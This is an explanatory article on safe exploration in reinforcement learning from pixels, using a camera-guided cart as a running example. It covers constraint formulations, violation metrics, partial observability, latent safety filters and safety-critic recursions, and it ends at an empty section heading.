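# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning from pixels: estimating the risk of constraint violations and slowing robots down

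## Learning from camera images without breaking constraints

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for their results, and gradually learns to choose actions with good results more often. Researchers have used it to teach robots to walk, handle objects and find their way around. On a physical robot, however, errors can be disruptive. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, somebody has to wipe up the milk and put the carton back before the robot can continue learning.

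Research on safe exploration tries to limit the damage a robot does while it is still learning. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, defined the problem as building agents that stay within their safety limits from the start of learning, not only in regular use. This is harder when the robot relies only on a camera. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks with safety limits, conclude that learning safe policies from pixels is still largely unsolved.

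### The learning loop

Suppose a small cart, whose only navigation sensor is a camera on its front, has to learn to drive down a corridor to a door at the far end. A box stands somewhere in the corridor. Several times a second, the cart receives a camera image, which is its observation. Its policy, a neural network, maps this observation to an action, which consists of a steering angle and a speed. The cart then moves and receives a reward. A simple reward is −1 for every step on which the cart has not reached the door and 0 when it does, so faster arrivals score higher. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses a reward of this kind because finer measures of progress are difficult to compute from images. An episode is one attempt, which starts at the starting line and ends at the door or in some other way. The training algorithm periodically adjusts the network to make actions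 with higher total reward more likely.

At the beginning the policy is untrained, so its actions are close to random. This randomness is useful because the cart has to try going around the left side of the box for the policy to learn that this way is shorter, but it also makes the cart hit the box.

The state here is the full physical situation, including the cart's position and speed, the box's position and weight, and whether the floor is wet. The observation is only what the camera records. A single image shows the front of the box but not its weight or the cart's speed. Papers on learning from images often use the same symbol *s* for the image and the state, as Wilcox and colleagues do, which hides this difference. Tomilin and colleagues measured its effect by training the same simulated robots twice, once from lists of sensor readings and once from images of 64 by 64 pixels. On five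 of their eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, even with the safety limit switched off. On the other three, policies trained from images earned less reward and stayed within the limit less reliably than those trained from sensor readings.

### A limit on the probability of a violation

The cart's designer has to specify what it must not do, usually with a violation indicator *C* that is 1 in forbidden states and 0 in all others. Here, *C* is 1 whenever the cart touches the box or a wall. Thananjeyan and colleagues prefer this yes-or-no signal to a graded one because people find it easier to provide. The cart is not given *C* in advance but receives its value after each step, for instance from a switch in the bumper.

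With the indicator in place, the decision problem is to find the policy that solves

maximise E[ R₀ + R₁ + … + R_T ]  subject to  P( C(s_t) = 1 for some t ≤ T ) ≤ δ

The left side is the expected total reward over an episode of *T* steps. The right side is the probability that the policy enters a forbidden state at any time in the episode, and δ is the designer's limit on that probability. With δ = 0.01, the cart is allowed to touch something in one episode out of a hundred. Wilcox and colleagues state the problem in essentially this form.

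The constraint applies to the future as well as the present. A cart heading for the box at full speed from half a metre away has not yet violated the constraint, so *C* is still 0, but the probability of a violation is close to 1. Much of the field therefore works on estimating that probability, often with a learned function called a safety critic.

A simpler approach is to drop the constraint and subtract a penalty from the reward each time the robot makes contact. The designer then has to decide how much saved time justifies a collision. With a penalty of 10 points per contact and 1 point per step, a route that saves 11 steps scores higher even if it causes one collision, and the training algorithm will find it. Tomilin and colleagues included a method of this type in their benchmark. Its trained policies used sensor readings in simulation and stayed within the safety limit in half of the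 24 combinations of task and difficulty.

### Three readings of "safe"

Researchers define a safe policy in different ways. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven formal definitions, and three interpretations of safety account for most of the differences among them.

Safety most commonly means a low expected cost per episode. Every bad step adds some cost, and the average total has to stay under a budget. This definition is popular because the sum of costs has the same mathematical structure as the sum of rewards, so existing algorithms need little change. The standard can be lenient. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, call a policy safe if its total cost per episode averages less than 25.

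In the constrained problem above, safety means a low probability that an episode contains any violation. The number of bad steps within an episode makes no difference.

The strictest reading allows no violation at any step. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, point out that such a policy must also avoid states that are harmless in themselves but from which no action rules out a later violation. They find these states by starting from the forbidden states, adding the states where every available action might lead to a forbidden one, and repeating this backwards towards the start of the episode. The cart must therefore brake well before it reaches the box.

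The readings can lead to different decisions about the same two policies. Suppose one cart brushes the box lightly in every episode, at a cost of 1. Another avoids the box in 99 episodes out of 100, but in the remaining one hits it at full speed and breaks its camera, at a cost of 100. Both have an expected cost of 1 per episode, so any limit on expected cost allows both or neither. Limiting the probability of a violation to 5% instead allows the cart that breaks its camera and rules out the one that brushes the box, which is probably not what the camera's owner wants. The strictest reading, which permits no violations, rules out both.

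Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that expected cost treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They propose measuring the longest unbroken run of costly steps in an episode, which separates a long scrape along the wall from scattered touches that add up to the same number of steps. Their measure would still not pick out one short, violent impact, and neither would the indicator *C*, which is 1 for both a touch and a crash. A designer who cares about the difference has to build it into the definition of a forbidden state, for example by forbidding only contacts above a certain speed.

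An inequality that Wachi and colleagues use in their survey connects the first two readings: the probability of any violation in an episode is never greater than the expected number of violating steps, because every episode with a violation has at least one such step. Keeping the expected number below 0.05 therefore keeps the probability below 5%. But a low probability does not guarantee a low expected number. If a cart gets wedged against the box for 200 steps in one episode out of a hundred, the violation probability is 1% and the expected number of violating steps is 2. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about collisions: limiting expected cost, with a suitable cost function, can enforce a limit on their probability, but the two problems are not equivalent. They do become equivalent if the episode ends at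 the first contact, as Thananjeyan and colleagues assume, because no episode can then contain more than one.

### During training or afterwards

Any of these standards can apply to the finished policy alone or to every policy that the robot tries during training. Mestres and colleagues note that common methods of constrained learning generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout training. One reason is that many of these methods increase the weight on safety when the measured cost exceeds the budget, so violations occur before the correction.

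A final score can miss constraint violations that happened during training. In one CRAX task, a simulated humanoid must walk without breaking a speed limit. All four constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues followed through training finished within the budget, but three had exceeded it along the way, one by more than the whole budget on average. The fourth, FOCOPS, stayed within it but barely learned to walk. These methods learned from sensor readings rather than camera images. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had earlier reported that several methods violated constraints heavily during training in simulation, regardless of how safe their final policies were.

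One way to avoid the problem is to do all the learning in a simulator and move only the finished policy to the robot. Mestres and colleagues did this with a humanoid robot and a small drone, using a method whose theory assumes that the policy receives the state. Constraint violations during training then cause no physical damage, but the approach depends on how closely the simulator matches the real world. For a cart in a corridor, the designer may not have a simulator that accurately reproduces how light falls on a box, in which case the cart has to do some of its learning in the corridor itself.

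### Where the examples of violations come from

A robot that has to avoid constraint violations needs to know what leads to them, and the direct way to learn this is to commit some. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, regard violations as unavoidable when the safety cost is unknown and seldom appears. Xiong and colleagues show mathematically that an agent that starts with no knowledge cannot reach zero violations, and that in the worst case the accumulated violation must grow at least in proportion to √(*ST*), where *S* is the number of possible states and *T* the number of steps taken. Their algorithm comes close to that rate, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero as learning goes on. But the result is for problems with a finite list of states that the agent can visit and keep track of individually, and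 a camera doesn't provide such a list.

Some of the examples may already exist as offline data, which is experience recorded before the robot starts to learn, so they need not all come from uncontrolled accidents. The cart's owner might have logs from an earlier project in the same corridor that include collisions. The logs can be from a different task, since a collision on the way to a different door is just as informative.

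People can also produce violations deliberately, under supervision. For their navigation experiments, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the robot at various points and steered it towards the nearest obstacle, so that it had examples of contact before it began to explore. They did this in simulation and on a physical surgical robot that worked from overhead camera images. In a simulated task where an arm lifts one block without toppling its neighbours, as few as 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance, but results were much worse with fewer.

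The remaining source is the robot's own mistakes, provided they do little damage. A cart can learn that the box is solid by bumping into it very slowly.

In the first two cases the violations still happen, but earlier and under better control. Published totals also tend to omit them, because counting starts when the robot begins to learn by itself. The comparison in *Recovery RL* is fair in this respect, because every method that used a safety critic received the same recordings, but a low count after such preparation understates how many collisions the robot needed in total.

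### Counting violations

The simplest measure is the total number of violations during training. Dividing it by the number of episodes or steps gives a violation rate, which appears as the slope in a plot of the total over time. The slope is informative when early violations are certain. On a simulated car-racing task with image input and a cost limit of zero, *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* treats a flattening curve as the sign of safe exploration. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the point in training by which 90% of all violations had occurred. An early point means that the robot learned quickly to avoid violations, but it doesn't show how many occurred.

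Tomilin and colleagues measure how far the cost exceeds the budget, averaged over training and divided by the budget. A score of 0.5 means that the average excess was half the budget. Costs below the budget do not count toward the score, so a robot that stays just within a budget of 25 throughout training scores zero.

None of these numbers shows whether the robot learned its task. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore divide successes by violations, adding 1 to both counts to avoid division by zero. Four imaginary carts, each with 100 episodes behind it, show how the measures behave:

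| Cart | Successes | Violations | Violations per episode | Successes per violation (1 added to both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Careful | 60 | 5 | 0.05 | 10.2 |
| Bold | 80 | 20 | 0.20 | 3.9 |
| Reckless | 15 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The cart that stands still ranks best of the four by either the number or the rate of violations. The ratio ranks it below the careful and bold carts but above the reckless one, even though the reckless cart reached the door 15 times. The ratio also changes sharply when violations are rare. A cart with 40 successes and no collisions scores 41, and its first collision halves that to 20.5. This is a reason for caution with experiments on physical robots, which have few runs. *Recovery RL* had three for each method.

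A violation count is hard to interpret without the number of successes, because a cautious robot and an inactive one that has failed to learn the task can have the same count. In the simulations in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), a heavier penalty on violations reduced them but slowed learning. With the most cautious setting in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty*, the robot often did not learn the task at all. In the CRAX benchmark, one method's finished policies met the cost limit in 96% of cases, more often than any other method's, but earned the highest reward among the safe policies in only 2 of 24 cases.

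## Why unsafe states are hard to recognise in images

The cart's bumper switch registers a collision only after it has happened, so to prevent one, the cart has to recognise from its camera images that a collision is coming. This is difficult for several reasons, and a remedy for one often doesn't address the others.

### Small changes can matter more than large ones

A neural network receives an image of 64 by 64 pixels as a list of 12,288 numbers, three colour values between 0 and 255 for every pixel. A simple way to compare two images is to average the squared differences between their values. If somebody switches on a lamp in the corridor and every value rises by 20, the average is 400. If the lamp stays off but somebody stretches a thin wire across the corridor, darkening 30 pixels by 100 in each colour, the average is about 73. By this measure, the lamp changes the image more than five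 times as much as the wire, even though only the wire can stop the cart.

A network can learn a better measure of difference, but many networks are themselves trained on pixel differences. An encoder compresses the image into a latent state, a short vector of numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from it. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy, so it gives more weight to reproducing the lamp than the wire. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that most of an image is background irrelevant to the robot's actions, and that reproducing it makes the model less accurate in the few regions that are relevant.

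A busy background makes unsafe states even harder to recognise. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) put natural video behind simulated robots and trained them with Dreamer. Dreamer learns a world model that predicts how the latent state changes after each action, and it trains this model partly by reconstructing images. The moving background dominated the reconstruction error, and the robots made no significant progress on their tasks.

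One countermeasure is to change the training images at random so that the network learns to ignore such changes. Tomilin and colleagues shifted their images by a few pixels. Random changes in brightness could teach the cart to ignore the lamp in the same way. But the designer has to know beforehand which changes are harmless, and a network that has learned to ignore brightness may also ignore the shine of a wet floor.

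### What a camera does not record

A single image does not show the cart's speed, the weight of the box, or anything hidden from the camera, such as a second box around the corner. Researchers call this partial observability. Safe and unsafe states can therefore produce the same image, and no method that uses only that image can tell them apart.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied this problem in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, using a physical robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it looks unsafe, had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. One filter learned from colour camera recordings, and another also learned from an infrared camera, which records heat. In 20 trials after training, the filter with infrared lifted the pan every time, while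 the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of its trials. Near the limit, colour images often showed some melted wax but not how hot it was.

They also built a simulated version in which a vehicle had to leave a hot area before it overheated. The vehicle looked burnt in the colour images only after it had left the area. The colour-only filter learned to avoid images of a burnt vehicle, so it kept the vehicle in the hot area, where the vehicle overheated without visible damage.

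In another experiment with the physical arm, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill after it happened, but not whether the bottle contained rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the world model that used only colour images estimated the probability of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened for only one movement.

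Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, argue from theory that robots without access to the full state tend to underestimate future risk, but their proof is convincing only for reward. It compares the highest long-term totals a robot can achieve with and without this access, and more information never lowers the highest achievable total. The robot should minimise cost, however, and more information never raises the lowest achievable cost, so the inequality runs the other way. The experiments by Kim and colleagues show errors in both directions. Their colour-only model underestimated the risk of spilling rice, but with the wax it mostly raised false alarms. When it predicted 16 steps ahead, it wrongly expected a violation in 15% of all test cases and missed one in 2%.

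Missing information may also explain part of the gap between images and sensor readings in the CRAX benchmark. Tomilin and colleagues gave their simulated robots one frame at a time, which doesn't show how fast the robot is moving, while the sensor readings included speed. They trained the robots with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the safety limit, and with PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS, which are designed to keep within it. The images came either from a camera on the robot or from an outside camera, which pointed down at the scene in the navigation tasks.

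In all three tasks where learning from images produced useful policies, the robot was a simple rolling ball. It had to reach goals among hazards, push a block to a goal, or circle a point without leaving a boundary. The finished policies earned more reward from first-person images than from overhead ones, and no method learned to push the block from overhead images. The cost limit was also hardest to meet with overhead images. Results varied more between the ten repetitions of each experiment with images than with sensor readings.

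No method learned five of the tasks from images. Two of them involved a humanoid, which had to stay below a speed limit in one and walk under a low ceiling in the other. In the remaining three, a six-legged robot had to keep certain feet off the floor, a two-legged walker moved along a path with forbidden patches, and an arm reached for a target between hazards. A single frame cannot show whether the humanoid is breaking the speed limit. However, PPO also failed on these tasks, so part of the difficulty was learning the tasks at all.

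Some of the gap may come from tuning. The benchmark's search for better training settings used sensor readings, and changing one setting more than tripled the reward of PPO-Lagrangian on the block-pushing task. Missing information also doesn't fully explain the gap, because a network can fail to use information that is in the image. An overhead camera usually shows more of the surroundings than a first-person one, but it gave worse results.

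### What the encoder drops

An encoder that turns 12,288 numbers into a few hundred or fewer has to discard some information, and its training objective determines what. If the cart's encoder learns by reconstructing images, the thin wire contributes so little to the reconstruction error that the encoder can leave it out. If it does, the corridor has the same latent state with or without the wire.

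According to *StarWM* (2026), reconstruction overemphasises irrelevant detail, while methods without reconstruction can lose important information. StarWM reconstructs only the regions that a learned attention mechanism selects. The mechanism divides the image into a grid of 8 by 8 regions, which can be too coarse for tiny objects, so the wire might still disappear.

*Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) examined what three encoders keep by training decoders to rebuild images of robot-arm tasks from their latent states. With two of the encoders, the decoders recovered the broad layout of the scene but blurred or distorted parts of the robot and the objects. Doubling the decoder's depth did not fix this. The detail may still be in the latent states, but it is hard to recover, and a classifier that has to find the wire in them may have just as much trouble.

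If the encoder discards all information about a hazard, nothing after it can restore that information. Let *E* be the encoder, *o*₁ an image of the empty corridor and *o*₂ an image of the corridor with the wire. If *E*(*o*₁) = *E*(*o*₂) = *z*, a filter that reads the latent state and a proposed action *a* gives the same output *F*(*z*, *a*) for both images. It therefore either stops the cart in the empty corridor or lets it hit the wire. A larger classifier or a stricter threshold can change which of these errors occurs, but it cannot prevent both.

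Remembering earlier latent states does not always make unsafe states recognisable. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove this with a system whose state is two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The system becomes less safe as *x*₂ grows, but the encoder keeps only *x*₁. In one run *x*₂ stays at zero, while in another it starts slightly above zero and grows without limit. Because *x*₂ has no effect on *x*₁, the safe and unsafe runs have identical histories of latent states and actions. The world model predicts the latent state perfectly in both, so checking for prediction errors does not reveal the danger.

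This is an extreme case. If the hidden quantity shrinks by itself, or can reduce safety only by a limited amount, a filter can allow for it with a fixed margin. If it affects something that the encoder keeps, the robot can infer it, as a cart could infer that the floor is wet from how far it slides when it brakes. In the two-number system, if *x*₂ changes the speed of *x*₁ by *c* · *x*₂, the robot can estimate *x*₂ by dividing the unexplained part of that speed by *c*. When *c* is small, the division magnifies measurement errors, so the estimate is poor.

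### How many safe actions a filter has to refuse

Two different images almost never have exactly the same latent state, so a practical test has to treat similar states as the same. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of recorded safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action. A filter that gives one answer per cell and refuses every recorded unsafe action must also refuse these safe actions, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions it can refuse.

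Suppose the cart has recorded 1,000 safe actions and 100 unsafe ones, which fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions | Must the filter refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0 | No |
| B | 500 | 5 | Yes |
| C | 100 | 95 | Yes |

The overlap is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. Most of it comes from the five unsafe actions in cell B, so the measure is strict.

Mootz and colleagues applied it to a simulated ball that had to reach a goal in a maze without touching the walls or a block whose position changed between episodes. The robot received two successive camera images and the ball's position and speed, but only the images showed the block. The data were 3,000 episodes of random actions. An action counted as unsafe if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

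They compared three ways of using these safety labels. In the simplest, they trained the world model without labels, then used the labels to train a classifier that separates safe from unsafe actions in the world model's latent space. Joint training also uses the labels to train the world model, which should help its encoder retain information that predicts safety. The third method leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the labels alone. In every case, they set the filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

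| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the danger | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Joint training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a contact. With the separate encoder, about 7% did. The other two filters allowed even fewer contacts, mainly because they stopped the ball before it reached most of its goals.

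The clearest evidence that the encoder had lost the block comes from a test on 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one and unsafe in the other. The classifier on the world model could not tell the two scenes apart in any pair. With joint training it could in 10% of pairs, and with the separate encoder in 86%. In the original world model's latent space, the two scenes in a pair were typically about 100,000 times closer than unsafe scenes from different pairs. This encoder was trained to predict the next latent state rather than to reconstruct images, so encoders can also lose small objects under objectives other than reconstruction.

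The overlap needs more caution, because it depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many groups of latent states, it fell to 84–86% for the original world model and 37% for the separate encoder. A trained classifier can also separate safe from unsafe actions within a cell, which is why the simplest design refused 30% of safe actions rather than 96%. The refusal rates evidently depend on how easily the classifier can use the information as well as on what information is missing. The same type of classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the exact state, including the block's position, which is more than it refused with the separate encoder. The comparison also rests on one maze and a single training run for each version of the world model.

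### Few examples of violations

In the maze, 17% of the recorded actions were unsafe because the ball moved at random in a narrow space. A cart in a corridor would record a smaller share of unsafe actions, and that share would shrink further as its driving improved. If 50 of its 10,000 recorded images came just before a collision, a classifier that labelled every image safe would be right about 99.5% of them but miss every collision.

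Accuracy can be misleading. A simple classifier that Kim and colleagues trained was right 87% of the time on colour images of the wax. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe images and its accuracy on unsafe ones, was only 63%. Always answering "safe" would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. With infrared images, accuracy and balanced accuracy were both above 96%.

A designer can keep a network from labelling every image "safe" by giving the few unsafe examples as much total weight in training as the many safe ones. Kim and colleagues did this for their wax filters. Weighting does not make the examples more varied, though. If the cart has only hit the front of the box, the training data contain no example of it clipping a corner.

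A filter that works well on average can still miss many violations of a rare kind. In the maze, the classifier on the world model accepted about 2% of all unsafe actions, as intended, but 15% of those that were unsafe because of the block. If some collisions matter more than others, the filter's threshold has to be checked separately for each kind, which requires enough examples of each.

The number of unsafe examples required grows quickly as the safety limit becomes stricter. Mootz and colleagues set their thresholds by conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses the filter's scores on unsafe actions held back from training. To limit the probability of accepting an unsafe action to δ, the method needs at least 1/δ − 1 of these actions, which is 49 for a limit of 2% and 999 for a limit of 0.1%. They are easy to collect in a simulator, but a physical robot would have to violate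 the constraint almost a thousand times to support the stricter limit.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar images

If somebody installs a glass door in the corridor and the cart has never encountered one, its classifier may still estimate a 99.8% probability that driving on is safe.

A typical classifier computes a score from the latent state and converts it into a probability that the state is safe, using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of 2 becomes 88% and a score of 6 becomes 99.8%. Training adjusts the scores to separate the safe and unsafe examples in the data, but it has no examples to correct the scores of out-of-distribution images, which are unlike any in the data. If the encoder maps the glass door to nearly the same latent state as an empty corridor, the door gets a similarly high score. The probability depends only on the score, so it can be high even when the training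 data contain no similar image.

The failures with the rice bottle look similar but have a different cause. The robot had seen many images of the bottle, but they did not show what was inside, and more recordings from the same camera would not either. Images of glass doors would help the cart, because its errors come from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to too little data. A robot can try to detect such errors by estimating this uncertainty.

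Conformal calibration doesn't solve this problem, because its guarantee assumes that new unsafe actions come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. Even the final test in the maze departed from this assumption, because the threshold came from random actions while the filter checked actions that a planner had chosen. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to such actions for future work.

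### Which remedies help with which problem

Four common remedies are giving the network several successive images at once (stacked frames), giving it a memory that carries information between steps (recurrent memory), adding sensors, and training the encoder with safety labels. The table shows how much each can help.

| Problem | Stacked frames | Recurrent memory | Extra sensors | Safety labels for the encoder |
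|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel differences do not match danger | No | No | Partly: a distance sensor can detect objects that cover few pixels | Yes, for the kinds of danger in the labelled data |
| The image lacks information | Speed and direction only | Only what earlier observations revealed | Yes, with the right sensor | No |
| The encoder drops information | No | Only if the dropped part affects what the encoder keeps | Only if the new reading reaches the filter | Yes, mainly with a separate encoder |
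| Violations are rare | No | No | They can label violations but not supply more of them | No, the labels depend on violations |
| The image is unfamiliar | No | No | Sometimes | No |

Stacking frames is the simplest remedy. Two images taken a moment apart show how quickly the box is approaching, though not how heavy it is. The encoders in the maze experiment received two frames and the difference between them, but the original world model still lost information about the block.

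Recurrent memory covers a longer period, so the cart can account for a box that has left its field of view. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) presents an early method that combines memory with safety labels, and tests it in simulation. The method infers a latent state from past images and actions, and learns to predict the next image, the reward and the safety cost. A safety critic uses the latent state to estimate future cost.

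But even a history of observations may not reveal the agent's state. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives the example of an agent on a 49-square grid that receives one of only five observations, such as "edge" or "near-hazard". Many squares produce the same observation, so the full history does not generally show which square the agent is on. The colour-only wax filter also had a recurrent memory, and its encoder was trained partly on the safety labels, but it still failed in 85% of its trials because neither the memory nor the labels could supply the temperature.

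An extra sensor could make unsafe states easier to recognise, and it may be needed only during training. Kim and colleagues trained another filter for the wax task, which received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although at less consistent temperatures than the filter with an infrared camera, and usually earlier. It seems to have learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but not exactly when this was necessary. Huang and colleagues use the same idea in simulation, where they give the exact state to parts of the system used only for training.

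For information that the encoder has dropped, the separate encoder in the maze is the most promising of these remedies. Adding the labels to the world model's training changed little, although Mootz and colleagues tried only one weighting of the two objectives. However, the separate encoder was trained on 96,000 actions, of which roughly 16,000 were unsafe, far more collisions than anyone would want from a physical robot.

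If the robot can't get the missing information, it can only be more cautious. In the rice experiment, Kim and colleagues set the filters to let through about 12% of spills. To do this, the colour-only filter had to stop any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the threshold for the filter with the touch sensor was 24%. With a full bottle, both filters let the robot spill rice in 14% of trials. With an empty bottle, the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60% of the harmless pouring movements, compared with 18% for the colour-only filter.

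## Estimating the probability of a future violation

The estimated probability of a violation depends on the period it covers, which can be the next moment, the next second or the rest of the episode, and on what the robot will do in that time. A threshold such as the 2% or 24% in the rice experiment means little unless both are specified.

### Three kinds of estimate

The simplest estimator is a classifier that judges the current image, sometimes together with a proposed action. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained one for each of three Atari games. For four and a half hours, a person watched a learning agent play in slow motion and blocked every action about to cause a forbidden outcome, such as shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders. A neural network learned to imitate these decisions from the game images, then replaced the person for another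 12 to 24 hours of training. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent committed no violations, while an agent without oversight committed more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, where the ways to die are more varied, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

Saunders and colleagues chose only violations that a single action can prevent at the last moment. They excluded losing a point in Pong because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier. Similarly, an image taken just before the cart collides may be easy to classify, but by then it may be too late to brake.

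A fixed-horizon predictor takes the current image and the next *H* planned actions, and estimates the probability of a violation within those *H* steps. Kahn and colleagues built a collision predictor of this kind in 2017. The cart could use one to compare braking with driving on. But if *H* is 5 and the cart needs 8 steps to stop, a collision falls within the horizon only when it is already unavoidable.

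In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) used a simpler version that receives only the present state. They labelled the last *k* states before each catastrophe as dangerous and earlier ones as safe, and trained a network to tell them apart. They then subtracted a penalty proportional to the network's output from the agent's learning target. When *k* was too small, the penalty seemed not to help, because the network predicted danger only where the catastrophe was inevitable. In the video game Asteroids, the method increased the reward and reduced the number of lives lost. Since the network receives no planned actions, its predictions depend on how the agent was behaving when it collected the data.

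A safety critic receives the state and one proposed action, and estimates the probability of a future violation if the robot takes this action and follows its policy from then on. The estimate has no fixed horizon, and it does not need a plan because the policy determines the later actions.

### The recursion behind a safety critic

Let τ be the number of steps until the first violation. It is 0 if the present state already violates the constraint and infinite if no violation ever happens. The critic estimates

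Q(s, a) = E[ γ^τ ]

where *s* is the state, *a* is the proposed action and γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. A violation now counts as 1, a violation in three steps counts as γ³, and an episode without a violation counts as 0.

Averaging γ^τ over complete episodes would take a long time, but there is a shortcut. Let *c* be the violation indicator for the present state. If *c* = 1, then τ = 0 and Q = 1. If *c* = 0, the first violation is one step further from the present state than from the next one, so its value now is γ times its value then. Together, the two cases give

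Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here *s*′ is the next state, *a*′ is the action the policy chooses there, and E averages over both. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses this recursion in a method called Safety Q-functions, and *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan and colleagues) uses a critic of the same form.

The recursion makes it possible to train the critic on single recorded steps, each consisting of *s*, *a*, *c* and *s*′. For every step, the training algorithm samples an action *a*′ from the policy and computes a target:

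y = c + (1 − c) γ Q̄(s′, a′)

It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (Q(s, a) − y)². Q̄ is an older copy of the same network, which keeps the targets from shifting with every update.

At first, only the collision states have a target of 1. Once the network has learned these, the targets rise for the states one step before a collision, then for the states before those, so one collision can raise the estimates for many earlier states. Errors spread backwards in the same way, because the target for an earlier state includes the estimate for the state after it.

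If γ = 1, then γ^τ is 1 for every episode that contains a violation and 0 for every other episode, so Q is the probability of a violation. This requires the count to stop at the first violation, either because the episode ends there, as Srinivasan and colleagues assume, or because the factor (1 − *c*) excludes later steps from the calculation. Otherwise, Q would be the expected number of violating steps.

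With γ below 1, Q is lower than the probability of a violation, except where the violation has already happened or cannot happen. If a random event ended the episode with probability 1 − γ before each further step, Q would be the probability of a violation before that event. On average, the event would come after about 3 steps for γ = 0.7 and after 100 steps for γ = 0.99, so the discount limits how far ahead violations count, but gradually rather than with a sharp cutoff.

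### How the discount and the threshold interact

Suppose a cart next to a box has a 0.3 probability of hitting it on the next step. One step earlier, the cart has a 0.8 probability of moving next to the box. Everything else it might do is safe. The critic's estimate should be γ × 0.3 when the cart is next to the box, and γ × 0.8 times that value one step earlier. The designer has set a risk threshold of 0.2.

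| Discount γ | Estimate next to the box | Estimate one step earlier | When the estimate exceeds 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | One step before the cart reaches the box |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.194 | Only next to the box |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.06 | Never |

The cart is equally likely to hit the box in all three rows. The rows differ only in the discount, which determines whether the warning comes early, late or not at all.

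Srinivasan and colleagues used a default discount of 0.7 and a default threshold of 0.1. With these settings, a collision that is certain to happen in six steps has an estimate of 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, which is above the threshold. At seven steps the estimate is about 0.08, so the robot may continue. Six steps of warning is enough for a robot that can stop within that time.

The same settings can also allow actions that carry a small but persistent risk. If a robot faces a 4.7% risk of falling on every step, the recursion gives Q = 0.7 × (0.047 + 0.953 × Q), so Q is just under 0.1. Every action passes, yet the robot has a 76% probability of falling within 30 steps.

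Setting γ to 1 doesn't solve this, because over an unlimited time any constant risk makes a violation certain. Q would then be 1 for every action, so it couldn't be used to separate good actions from bad ones. The designer therefore has to choose the discount and the threshold together, taking into account the robot's stopping distance and the length of the task. Srinivasan and colleagues tune both before the robot starts its real task, because tuning them during the task would be unsafe. In a simulated navigation task with two pits of lava, their agent took the long way around at a threshold of 0.05 and went between the pits at 0.2.

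### Why the estimate belongs to one policy

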